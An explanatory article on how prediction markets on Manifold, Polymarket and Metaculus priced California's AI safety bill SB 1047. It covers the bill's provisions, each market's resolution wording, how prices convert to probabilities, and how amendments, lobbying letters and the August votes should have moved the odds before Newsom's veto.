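# How prediction markets priced California's SB 1047, from its passage to Governor Newsom's veto

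## What was SB 1047, and what does a market price say about a bill?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The legislature finished passing it on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. While the bill was pending, users of the websites Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus forecast whether it would become law. The first two are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Observers commonly read a contract's price as the probability of the event. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, with no betting.

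### What the bill required, and of whom

The bill applied to "covered models". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a copy of the bill text, defines a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and cost more than $100 million in computing. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a version that a developer made by training a covered model further also counted if the extra training used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could revise the computing thresholds but not the dollar figures.

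The bill's thresholds left out nearly everyone who works with AI. For that reason, Zvi, a blogger who supported the bill, put the spending test first in his long *Guide to SB 1047*. He wrote that a company had almost nothing to worry about if it spent less than $100 million training a model, or less than $10 million adapting a model that had cost at least $100 million to train, unless it rented out a very large computer cluster.

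According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the few developers above the bill's threshold needed two things before they began training a model: a way to shut it down fully and promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. They had to give the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol and keep a copy for as long as the model was available, plus five years. They could not release the model, or use it for much beyond testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 they also had to hire an outside auditor every year. They had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance and report safety incidents, and they could not retaliate against employees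 who took concerns to the state. The Attorney General could sue developers who broke the rules.

The bill required less of companies that rent out computing power. They would have had to assess whether a customer who bought enough of it to train a covered model intended to do so. To count as a cluster under the bill, machines needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

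The bill also called for two new public bodies. A Board of Frontier Models would have to approve the later regulations. It would have nine members, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. A consortium would plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research, but only if a future state budget paid for it.

SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in Sacramento means outside groups that formally back a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and the youth organization Encode Justice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists the bill's early supporters and opponents. In a spring list that CalMatters reproduces, the supporters include AI safety organizations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life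 Institute, a few start-ups and an iron workers' council. Nearly all the opponents are trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The big AI companies and several national politicians took sides over the summer.

Supporters based their case on models that did not exist yet. Encode Justice wrote that no publicly known model had crossed the computing threshold but that some soon would, and the Center for AI Safety argued that the next generation might have dangerous new capabilities. Chamber of Progress replied that the bill favored the largest existing models, and others built on them, over newcomers, though it liked CalCompute. A coalition of trade associations objected that federal agencies were already writing testing guidelines for large models, and that a separate California rulebook would add cost and confusion without a matching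 gain in safety. Wiener answered concerns about innovation by saying that only a handful of developers would have any new duties. These arguments don't settle whether the bill was good policy, but traders only needed to predict whether the legislature would pass it and Newsom would let it become law.

### The route to the governor's desk

A California bill that passes one chamber goes to the other. If the second chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the first for a concurrence vote, in which members accept or reject the changes. Wiener's bill started in the Senate, and the Assembly amended it several times, most importantly in August, so it needed three floor votes.

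The dates and counts below come from the official bill history, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Secondary accounts differ on the Assembly vote; the official count is 48–16, with 15 members not voting.

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
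| 15 August | The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments, 11–3 |
| 22 August | The Assembly amends it for the last time |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate concurs in the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches Governor Newsom, at 3 p.m. |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |
| 30 September | Deadline for the governor to act |

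Support in the Senate barely moved between May and August, from 32 votes to 30. Opposition went from one vote to nine.

Newsom could then sign the bill, veto it, or do neither, in which case it would become law without his signature after the deadline. The deadline was 30 September for bills that the legislature had passed before 1 September and that were in the governor's hands on or after that date (CalChamber 2024). SB 1047 met both conditions. The third option matters for pricing the bill because it meant Newsom couldn't block SB 1047 by leaving it unsigned, as a US president can with some late bills. He could stop it only by vetoing it by 30 September.

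### Why traders could ignore an override

On paper, the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. For SB 1047, that meant 27 of 40 votes in the Senate and 54 of 80 in the Assembly. *Governor's Vetoes* (Hummelt and Fuentes, 2024), the Senate's official file of that season's veto letters, gives the Senate figure.

Sources date the last successful override to 1979 or 1980, depending on whether they count line-item vetoes, which strike a single sum of money out of a bill. Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, traces the last override of a whole bill to July 1979, when lawmakers revived a measure restricting the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. It was their second override in 11 days, after one that gave state employees a retroactive pay increase. The most recent override of any kind was of a line-item veto in February 1980. State Senate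 researchers had counted 8,710 vetoes over four decades without an override, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021).

A statistical rule of thumb uses that record to put a rough upper limit on the override rate. If something has failed to happen in n tries, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. Here 3/8,710 is about 0.03%. The rule treats all vetoes as alike, but the veto of a famous bill is more likely to be overridden than the veto of a reporting requirement. Even if SB 1047 had been thirty times likelier than the average vetoed bill to get an override, its chance would still have been around 1%.

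About 90% of the 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support, CalMatters (2024) found, so the same members voting the same way could have overridden him nearly every time. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, attributed legislators' reluctance to override vetoes to party loyalty and self-protection. (Democrats held both chambers and the governorship.) The same article says the legislature had not attempted an override since 1979, but Republicans tried and failed in January 2012, over a bill about state parks. The Senate's Democratic leader, Darrell Steinberg, said then that an override required an issue of great importance and agreement between the leaders of both parties in the Senate that it was necessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto* (2012).

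A trader could safely treat Newsom's decision on SB 1047 as final. The bill was in a weaker position for an override than most vetoed bills. Its 30 votes in the Senate exceeded the 27 needed to override a veto, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short of the 54 needed there. Wiener would have had to find those six among colleagues who had voted no or had not voted, and ask them to defy a governor of their own party. The regular session had also ended on 31 August, four weeks before the veto.

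### From a price to a probability

A Yes share pays $1 if SB 1047 becomes law and nothing if it doesn't, while a No share pays $1 only if the bill fails. One of each always pays exactly $1 in total, so if a Yes share costs 46 cents, a No share costs about 54 cents.

Someone who thinks the bill has a 60% chance values a Yes share at 60 cents. They expect to make 14 cents by buying it at 46, and their buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% values a No share at 70 cents. They expect to make 16 cents by buying it at 54, which pushes the price of Yes down. Only someone who thinks the chance is 46% has no reason to trade. The argument for reading 46 cents as a 46% chance is that the price settles where buying of Yes and buying of No balance.

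A contract's price gives only an approximate probability. Traders can't get their money out until the question resolves or they find a buyer, so they may not bother to correct an error of two or three cents. A trader with a large stake in the outcome might also buy shares as insurance, at a price that looks too high. The price also depends on who trades. If the few people who know what the governor intends to do don't trade, the price won't reflect what they know.

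A market price for a bill also combines the chances of several events. Before the final votes, the chance that SB 1047 would become law was the chance that the legislature would pass it, multiplied by the chance that Newsom would then let it stand. With invented figures of 70% and 60%, the product is 42%. A fall from 42% to 35% could mean that traders thought the Assembly less likely to pass the bill or Newsom more likely to veto it, and readers could not tell which from the price alone. After the concurrence vote on 29 August, the legislature had passed the bill and there was no prospect of an override, so the price of a No share was an estimate of the chance of a veto.

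### Three ways to combine opinions

Polymarket is a real-money market where users trade with one another in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Because they lose money when they are wrong, they have a reason to look things up before betting and to stay out when they know nothing. Real money also gives well-informed users a reason to bet heavily, which moves the price more.

Manifold users bet with mana, play money they cannot cash out, so they risk their standing on the site and their ability to keep betting. When no other user wants the opposite side of a trade, the site takes it at a price set by a formula. In a simplified version, the site holds a pool of Yes and No shares, and the probability is the number of No shares divided by the total. With 100 of each, it starts at 50%. A user who spends 20 mana on Yes adds 20 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out enough Yes shares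 to bring the product of the two numbers back to its starting value of 10,000. That leaves 120 No shares and about 83 Yes shares, so the probability is now 59%. If the pool had held 1,000 of each, the same 20 mana would have moved the probability to only 51%. In a thin market, one with little money or trading in it, a nine-point jump may therefore reflect only one person's opinion.

Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, can revise them as often as they like, and earn points for accuracy. The site's community prediction is a median of their forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Ignoring the weights, if five people say 30%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 90%, the median is 45%, and it would still be 45% if the fifth person had said 55%. The median therefore limits the influence of any one forecaster, whether that person is badly wrong or has inside information. On either of the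 other sites, an insider could have kept buying until the price moved or their money ran out.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 1, for complete confidence in the wrong one, so lower is better. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. SB 1047 did not become law, so a forecast that gave it a 46% chance scores (0.46 − 0)² = 0.2116. If Newsom had signed the bill, the same forecast would have scored (0.46 − 1)² = 0.2916.

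Forecasters like this rule because it gives them no reason to report anything other than what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. But this holds only on average, and a poor forecast can still score well on a single bill like SB 1047. Someone who flipped a coin to choose between forecasts of 5% and 95% would have had an even chance of scoring 0.0025, far better than the careful forecaster at 46%.

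## What exactly were people forecasting on Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus?

At least eight questions about SB 1047's fate ran on Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus in 2024. Each question's resolution criteria, its written rules, determine whether the outcome counts as 1 or 0 in a Brier score, and these rules were not the same for every question. The veto left little doubt about how to resolve any of the questions. If Newsom had instead let the bill become law without signing it, some would have resolved Yes and others No.

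### Zvi's market

On 14 February 2024, a week after Wiener introduced the bill, Zvi Mowshowitz announced his Manifold market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. He would resolve it using his own judgment, with Yes meaning that SB 1047 had become law in a substantively similar form. He would not count a different bill with similar contents, or a version of SB 1047 so gutted that it did essentially nothing, but he expected to allow smaller changes.

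The exclusion of a gutted bill mattered most before the final votes, when legislators could still have passed SB 1047 in name only. They weakened the bill in August, and the biggest change, according to the Brookings think tank's commentary *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), stopped the Attorney General from suing over careless safety practices until critical harm had happened or was imminent. But the bill still required developers to write safety protocols and hire auditors, so it was far from gutted. After the Assembly's last amendments on 22 August, Newsom could only accept or reject the text, so the exclusion should have had almost no effect on the price.

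Zvi's deadline was vaguer. He asked whether the bill would become law by the end of the legislative session. The regular session ended on 31 August with the bill still unsigned, so on a strict reading the market could have resolved No on 1 September. It stayed open until the day of the veto, 29 September, and then resolved No.

Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version, in which people traded with sweepcash, a currency that gave them a chance at cash prizes. It had 103 traders and a volume of 5,994 sweepcash. The play-money version must have had a far larger volume in its own currency, mana. Manifold's list of top traders shows five people with combined profits of about 175,000, which is too much to have come from 5,994 in trading, so those profits are almost certainly in mana. A bet of 45,192 on No is almost certainly in mana too, although Manifold displayed it with a mana sign in one place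 and a sweepcash sign in another.

### Two questions about the governor alone

Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* let traders bet on whether he would sign the bill, veto it, or do neither by the deadline. By 20 September it had 35 traders and a volume of about 23,000 mana, or 23 times the 1,000 mana that Manifold gave each new user for free. Under the market's terms, a partial veto, in which Newsom struck out some parts of the bill and the rest survived, would not count as a veto.

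A simpler Manifold question, "Will Newsom veto SB 1047?", allowed only yes or no. "No" covered both Newsom signing the bill and letting it become law without his signature. Because the bill was already on his desk and an override had no realistic chance, a 75% chance of a veto meant a 25% chance that the bill would become law.

### Polymarket and Metaculus

Polymarket's contract had a volume of about $554,000, from 519 traders who made 3,360 transactions averaging $165 each. Its description called the bill "currently being debated in the state assembly", so the description predates the Assembly's vote on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported the vote that evening in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*.

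The contract would resolve to Yes if the bill became law by 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 30 September, and to No if the Assembly failed to pass it by 31 August. Trading would continue to the end of September even after a veto, in case the legislature overrode Newsom.

Keeping the contract open added a little to the volume. In the last trades, No shares sold for 99.8 or 99.9 cents, when hardly anyone can have doubted the result. One trader sold 3,348 of them at 99.8 cents, giving up less than $7 to get about $3,341 back early. Volume also counts the same dollar each time someone trades it, so $554,000 is much more than traders had at risk at any one time.

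Metaculus question 26976, *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?*, had the narrowest terms of the three main forecasts. Despite the word "enacted" in its title, it required the legislature to pass the bill and the governor to sign it into law before 1 October. A Manifold market of the same name reproduces these criteria.

That Manifold market was a mirror, a play-money market that would resolve however Metaculus resolved the original. It ended with 28 traders and a volume of about 33,000 mana, and it closed as No on 1 October. Its price came from Manifold users betting mana and was separate from Metaculus's community prediction, though the two are easy to confuse because Manifold put "[Metaculus]" at the front of the title.

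### If Newsom had neither signed nor vetoed

Earlier California governors had let bills become law unsigned, but Newsom had not yet done so when California Globe looked into the practice. Capitol Weekly quotes the constitutional rule, which let him return the bill "on or before September 30". FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* gives the certificate for a bill that becomes law unsigned, which states that the bill "remained with the Governor through September 30". If Newsom had neither signed nor vetoed SB 1047, it would therefore have become law at midnight at the end of 30 September.

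If Newsom had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, it would have become law one minute after Polymarket's 11:59 p.m. deadline, so a literal reading of the contract gives No. Holders of Yes shares would surely have protested, and with a decent case, since it seems unlikely that whoever drafted the contract meant to exclude an unsigned law by one minute. That argument would not have worked on Metaculus, which required a signature. Zvi had asked only whether the bill became law, so his market would almost certainly have resolved Yes.

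An override would have produced a different split in how the questions resolved, because a bill passed over a veto becomes a statute without the governor's signature, according to Justia's *California Constitution*. The table applies each question's wording to the three ways SB 1047 could have become law.

| Question | Site | Newsom signs | Law without a signature | Override by 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
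| Zvi's market | Manifold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign, veto or neither | Manifold | "Sign" | "Neither" | "Veto" |
| "Will Newsom veto SB 1047?" | Manifold | No | No | Yes |
| SB 1047 becomes law | Polymarket | Yes | No, if read literally | Yes |
| Question 26976 | Metaculus | Yes | No | No |
| Mirror of question 26976 | Manifold | Yes | No | No |

One more sentence in the rules would have settled whether a bill that became law without Newsom's signature counted as Yes. Manifold's *Will California require cars to warn drivers for excessive speeding?*, about another of Wiener's bills awaiting Newsom's decision, expressly counted that outcome as Yes. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?*, which combined whether the bill became law with whether Meta would openly release its Llama 4 model, listed only a signature under "become law".

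### Comparing the prices on 20 September

These differences in wording should have shown up in the prices. On 20 September, Manifold's three-way market stood at 17% for a signature, 77% for a veto and 6% for an unsigned law, and related questions were listed beside it with their own prices. All of these prices date from after 17 September, when Polymarket's price fell from 46% to 20%, as Zvi recounts in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

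| Manifold question | Price on 20 September | Implied chance of law by any route | Implied chance of a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, veto or neither | 17% / 77% / 6% | 23% | 17% |
| "Will Newsom veto SB 1047?" | 75% | 25% | |
| Zvi's market | 26% | 26% | |
| Mirror of the Metaculus question | 23% | | 23% |

The widest gap is between 17% for "sign" and 26% in Zvi's market, and most of it comes from wording. Zvi's market also counted the bill becoming law without a signature, which the three-way market put at 6%. Adding that to the 17% gives 23%. The other three points are a disagreement about the same event. Zvi's exclusion of a gutted bill can't explain them, because it could only have lowered his price, which was the higher of the two. The veto question's implied 25% is so close to his 26% that rounding could explain nearly all of the difference.

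The mirror market fits worst. It stood at 23%, though it required a signature and so should have matched the 17% for "sign". Some of its traders may have read "enacted" in the title and skipped the criteria, in which case they were pricing the chance that the bill would become law by any route. Or they may have read the criteria and thought a signature more likely than the other market's traders did. Both explanations are consistent with the prices.

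Whatever Newsom did, a trader could have profited from the mismatch by buying a "sign" share for 0.17 mana and a No share in the mirror for 0.77, or 0.94 for the pair. The "sign" share would pay 1 mana if he signed, and the No share would pay 1 if he didn't. The gain would have been about 6% in ten days, but in play money, and in markets this small a few purchases would have moved both prices enough to eliminate it.

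Probabilities of 20% for a signature, 75% for a veto and 5% for an unsigned law fit all of these prices to within three points. The four markets therefore all implied that a veto was about three times as likely as the bill becoming law, and we can't infer anything about Newsom from differences of two or three points between them. The 6% for an unsigned law looks high for something he had apparently never done, but traders had little incentive to correct it, since someone certain that it would not happen would have had to stake 0.94 mana to win 0.06.

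### The kill-switch market

Another Manifold question, *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law with the "kill switch" requirement?* (2024), concerned the rule that developers must be able to shut their models down. Traders disagreed about what the bill required. The question's creator wrote that the rule could amount to a ban on open-source release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. Developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so if the bill required them to, nobody could lawfully release a large model this way.

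One commenter replied that the bill had never required developers to shut down derivatives (versions made by modifying the model) outside their control. The original text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, its copies and its derivatives on all machines "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". The creator wasn't sure who that person was, but conceded that the commenter might be right to read it as the developer. An update on 23 August confirmed that the market would end as No if the bill did not require developers to shut down derivatives outside their control.

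Zvi had read the definition the same way as the commenter in February, and disliked it because a shutdown in a real emergency would have to reach every copy. Brookings also treats the early drafts as clear on this point but finds the 20 June amendment confusing. That version limited the shutdown of derivatives, including unmodified copies, to those "controlled by a developer", but it also applied the requirement to "a covered model" with no such limit. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, came out against the bill after that amendment and argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. The final amendments added the missing limit. The commenter was right about the first and last drafts, but readers of the June text had some excuse for confusion.

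The title was also a poor guide to what people were betting on, even after the creator corrected it. It had originally asked whether the bill would "pass", until another commenter pointed out that legislatures pass bills and governors sign them. One trader offered to bet 500 mana on No at 5%, paying 0.95 for each share that would return 1 if the market ended as No, for a profit of about 26 mana. The market would have ended as No even if Newsom had signed the bill, although the bill did require a shutdown capability for models under the developer's control. Someone who saw only the title might have taken the 5% as a forecast that Newsom would almost certainly reject the bill.

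## How did the odds move while the bill was in the legislature?

The archived market pages can't show how the odds of SB 1047 becoming law moved during its six and a half months in the legislature, because they contain no dated price from before the final vote on 29 August. The copy of Zvi's Manifold market has its rules, its result and comments from around the day of the veto. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists only the closing ones. The stored Metaculus page gives the question and its answer. Zvi quoted no price when he announced his market in February, and he gave no odds when he discussed the bill at length in *AI #78*, his newsletter for 22 August.

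Three Manifold figures related to SB 1047 don't measure its chance of becoming law. In August Zvi quoted 81% from a lightly traded market on whether a developer could get an audit for less than $500,000 if the bill became law. An undated 53% comes from *Assuming SB 1047 is passed …*, a market on whether California would raise the bill's computing threshold by 2030, which was also conditional on the bill becoming law. If such a condition fails, Manifold cancels the market and refunds the bets, so in principle the price should not depend on how likely traders think the bill is to become law. The 5% offer in the kill-switch market concerned which shutdown rule the bill contained.

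Even without prices, we can consider how each event should have moved them. That depends on whether the event changed the bill's chances of passing the legislature, its chances of being signed by Newsom, or both.

### Two risks in one price

Until the final votes, the price of a Yes share covered both the legislature and Newsom. As a formula:

P(law) = P(passes) × P(not vetoed, given passage)

At a hypothetical price of 40%, the bill's implied chance of surviving the governor's desk depends on its chance of passing the legislature. If passage is 80% likely, the implied chance is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%. It falls to 42% if passage is 95% likely and rises to 67% if passage is 60% likely. The same price is therefore consistent with a governor who is more likely to approve the bill or more likely to veto it. A second market, on passage alone, would have provided the probability needed to tell which.

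The words "given passage" matter because the risk of the bill failing in the legislature and the risk of a veto may not be independent. Zvi linked them in *AI #78*, writing that if Newsom made it known that he didn't want the bill, it probably wouldn't reach him. If that is right, the bill reaching Newsom's desk is mild evidence that he might sign it.

The bill's passage can slightly raise the estimated chance that Newsom favors it, even if he has said nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he is equally likely to favor the bill and to oppose it, and that the legislature would pass it 90% of the time if he favored it and 70% of the time if he opposed it. Then there is a 45% chance that the bill passes and he signs it, and a 35% chance that it passes and he vetoes it, so the chance of passage is 80%. Once the bill has passed, the chance that he favors it and will sign it is 45/80, or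 about 56%, up from the 50% chance that he favored it before the vote.

The shift would be smaller if Newsom kept his opinion to himself, since legislators couldn't act on it. As of 22 August, according to Zvi, he was "not telling". A governor might also be willing to let a bill pass and then veto it, in which case passage would not be evidence of his intentions.

### From February to the Senate vote

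The bill drew little attention at first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* describes newspaper coverage that few people noticed, then a sudden wave of strong objections on social media and in newsletters. Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, had written against the bill the day after its text appeared and considers himself its first public critic.

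The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), the introduction to a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said the bill hadn't attracted much notice until that vote. The firm became one of the bill's main opponents. Midha and Harris also wrote that an Assembly vote in August would "cement it into law", which leaves out the Senate's concurrence vote and the governor's decision. A trader who made that mistake would have priced Yes at the probability that the bill passed the legislature, with no allowance for a veto, and paid too much.

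The Senate vote removed one way the bill could fail, so it should have raised the price, but only to the extent that the result surprised traders. The 32–1 margin was also not a good guide to the bill's chances in the Assembly. The bill still had to pass several committees there, and most of the large companies and national politicians who later fought over it had not yet commented publicly.

At least one Manifold user had been pessimistic, buying 10 mana of No in the market on the computing threshold and commenting that the bill "probably won't pass". The comment is undated but was probably written before 21 May, because it appears below one that reports the Senate vote, in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest. Manifold would have refunded the 10 mana if the bill had failed, so the purchase wasn't a bet against the bill. The user also reasoned that 2030 left little time to raise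 the threshold, and only that reason could have made the purchase profitable.

Newsom was asked about the bill that same month. According to a CalMatters report copied on Longterm Wiki, he said at a symposium on generative AI that California had to respond to calls for regulation but avoid overdoing it. The public broadcaster KQED wrote that he "equivocated". His answer was equally consistent with signing and vetoing the bill, so it gave traders almost no reason to change their estimates.

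### What the amendments took out

The bill changed substantially in the Assembly. An early version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any other model of similar ability. Critics disliked the similar-ability test and feared that the 10^26 threshold would cover more and more developers as computing became cheaper. Wiener's side responded with the $100 million spending test, which Zvi says "went over much better". The August amendments added the $10 million test for modified models.

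The AI company Anthropic had the most visible influence on the August text. In July it wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators made a list of changes. AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation* summarizes the letter. Anthropic had reason to write to the chair, who could help to change SB 1047 or kill it. The committee reviews what bills would cost the state, and each August it stops many of them without a public debate.

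The committee approved the bill on 15 August with substantial amendments. The new text dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state agency for the largest models. It also dropped the threat of perjury charges over what developers told the state and a requirement that cloud providers and developers charge uniform prices. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply in ordinary negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. In return, they would have to publish their safety protocols, with redactions.

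Zvi checked the new text against Anthropic's letter. The table gives his verdicts on its six main requests.

| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Greatly limit enforcement before any harm has happened | Mostly granted, though the state could still ask a court to order a careless developer to act |
| Count the quality of a developer's safety protocol when judging its care | Granted |
| Drop the Frontier Model Division | Granted |
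| Drop the uniform pricing rules | Granted |
| Drop the customer checks for companies renting out computing power | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly granted |

By Zvi's count, Anthropic got five of its nine smaller requests in full or nearly so and three in part. Legislators refused to extend the time for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days, because 72 hours matched an existing rule for cybersecurity incidents. Zvi called the overall result very good for Anthropic. Anthropic was less satisfied and thought the changes went about halfway.

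Zvi thought the amended bill was more likely to pass than the old one. Legislators could now vote for a bill that created no new agency and that several former critics found acceptable. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who had said the earlier version went too far, called the new one "very reasonable". Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said the amendments had dealt with his two main concerns, though he didn't fully endorse the bill. Wiener lost few supporters over the changes. The AI researcher Gary Marcus was heartbroken by them but still supported the bill.

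The August amendments need not have changed Newsom's mind. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' science committee, agreed that the bill was considerably better but still said it should not pass. She said that there was little evidence for the risks it addressed, that it would hurt open-source development and that its thresholds were arbitrary. She also said that guarding against catastrophes such as nuclear or biological attacks was the federal government's job. Wiener could adjust a threshold, but he could not make the bill federal or provide evidence about models that nobody had built. If Newsom was mainly listening to people with objections like these, the amendments would have done little to change his view.

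Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amendments raised the bill's chance of passage from 60% to 80% and left its chance of avoiding a veto, if it passed, at 50%. The price would rise from 30% to 40%. Someone watching the chart might conclude that Newsom had become less likely to veto the bill, even though the whole increase came from the higher chance of passage.

The amendments could also have improved the bill's chances with Newsom. They brought Anthropic close to endorsing it, so if he wanted to sign, he could point to a leading AI company that thought the bill workable. Dean Ball agreed that the new version was better but still predicted a veto.

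### Who wrote to whom

People who wanted to influence the bill could appeal to the legislators, who could still amend or reject it, or directly to Newsom. KQED reported that by early August, industry had already written open letters warning of damage to California's technology economy. The table lists the most prominent interventions that followed, along with Anthropic's first letter.

| Date (2024) | From | Addressed to | Position |
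|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | Chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee | Would support the bill if amended |
| 6 August | Fei-Fei Li, in *Fortune*, magazine | The public | Against |
| 15 August | Eight members of Congress from California | Newsom | Asked for a veto |
| 16 August | Nancy Pelosi | The public | Against |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Wiener | Against, and for federal rules |
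| 21 August | Anthropic | Newsom | Benefits probably exceed costs |
| 26 August | Elon Musk, on X | The public | California should "probably" pass it |

Only two of these were addressed to Newsom: the letter from the members of Congress, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic's second letter, which leaned in favor of it.

The members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto 13 days before the Assembly voted. They may simply have wanted to put their opposition on the record, but writing to him rather than to the legislature suggests that they thought the bill would probably pass. The letter was therefore a hint to traders that the bill was more likely to get through the legislature but less likely to be signed, and its net effect on the price could have been close to zero. The members also wrote on the day that the committee approved the amendments, so they were criticizing a text that was about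 to change.

Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". In her statement, she relied heavily on other opponents, citing Lofgren's concerns and the letter to Newsom from her House colleagues, and referring readers to Li, who had warned that the bill would stifle innovation and harm the country's AI industry. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who had covered the campaign, objected that the statement contained basically no arguments of its own.

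That overlap affects how much the August opposition should have moved a price. If Pelosi was repeating the warnings from Li and the House members, a trader who had already taken those into account learned little from her about the bill's faults. She did add her own standing with Newsom, a fellow California Democrat, which traders began to consider seriously once the bill was on his desk.

Wiener replied to Pelosi that the bill covered only the largest developers and that he had made many changes in response to critics, including people who work on open-source AI. Li's admirers call her the godmother of AI, and Wiener pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, often called its godfathers, supported the bill. He also listed cases in which California had passed a law before Congress did. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, sent the House members a reply accusing them of repeating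 false industry claims.

OpenAI sent its letter to Wiener a day before the Assembly amended the bill for the last time. Its main objection was that Congress, not a state, should regulate the most capable models. In his post *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the supporters' answer, which is that everyone would prefer a federal law but Congress has almost no chance of passing one soon. Wiener could not have met OpenAI's objection, or Lofgren's version of it, by rewriting a clause, but Newsom could easily adopt it if he wanted a reason to veto the bill. Some former OpenAI employees, who had left partly over the company's approach to safety, soon published a criticism of the letter.

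Anthropic's second letter was more favorable than its first, though it stopped short of an endorsement. By then the company had no more amendments to seek from the committee, so it wrote to Newsom, who would decide whether to sign the bill. A trader might have expected the letter to raise the second factor in the formula slightly, since it showed Newsom some industry support for the bill, but OpenAI had come out against the bill the same day.

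Musk's post came two days before the Assembly vote. His support should have surprised few people who followed the debate, because he had worried publicly about AI catastrophes for years. Ball noted in *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded before the post, that Musk had said nothing about the bill, and guessed that he wanted it to pass. Traders who had made the same guess had little reason to change their bets when Musk confirmed it. It's also unclear how much his support influenced Newsom, a Democrat, while Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump.

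### The votes of 28 and 29 August

The podcast also contains the clearest forecast from just before the votes. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked his guests whether the bill would pass and whether Newsom would sign it. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, thought he might have to excuse himself from giving odds. Ball predicted that the legislature would pass the bill and Newsom would veto it.

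He was right on both counts. He gave no probabilities, so his forecast can't receive a Brier score. But if he thought a veto more likely than not, his fair price for the bill becoming law must have been below 50%, however sure he was that the legislature would pass it.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the count that day as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but the official record has 48–16. The Assembly lets members change their votes after the roll call if the result stays the same, so one member switching from yes to no would account for the difference. Both counts were well above the 41 votes the bill needed. The Senate concurred the next day with 30 votes, nine more than it needed.

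At that point P(passes) became 1, so the price of the bill becoming law should have risen to the chance traders gave it of getting past Newsom, even if they had learned nothing new about him. The more they had doubted passage, the larger the rise would be. From the hypothetical price of 40%, it would go to 50% if traders had thought passage 80% likely, but only to 42%, a barely visible move, if they had thought it 95% likely.

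A rise in the price when the bill passed shows whether traders changed their minds about Newsom only if we know how likely they had thought passage was. Suppose they had given passage an 80% chance and the price was 40%. Passage alone should have raised the price to 50%, so a jump to 60% would mean that traders had also become more optimistic that Newsom would sign, while a price still at 40% would mean they had become more pessimistic. But an observer who didn't know about the 80% could explain either result without any change in traders' view of Newsom. The price would also have risen from 40% to 60% if they had thought passage only 67% likely, and it would have stayed at 40% if they had been sure of passage.

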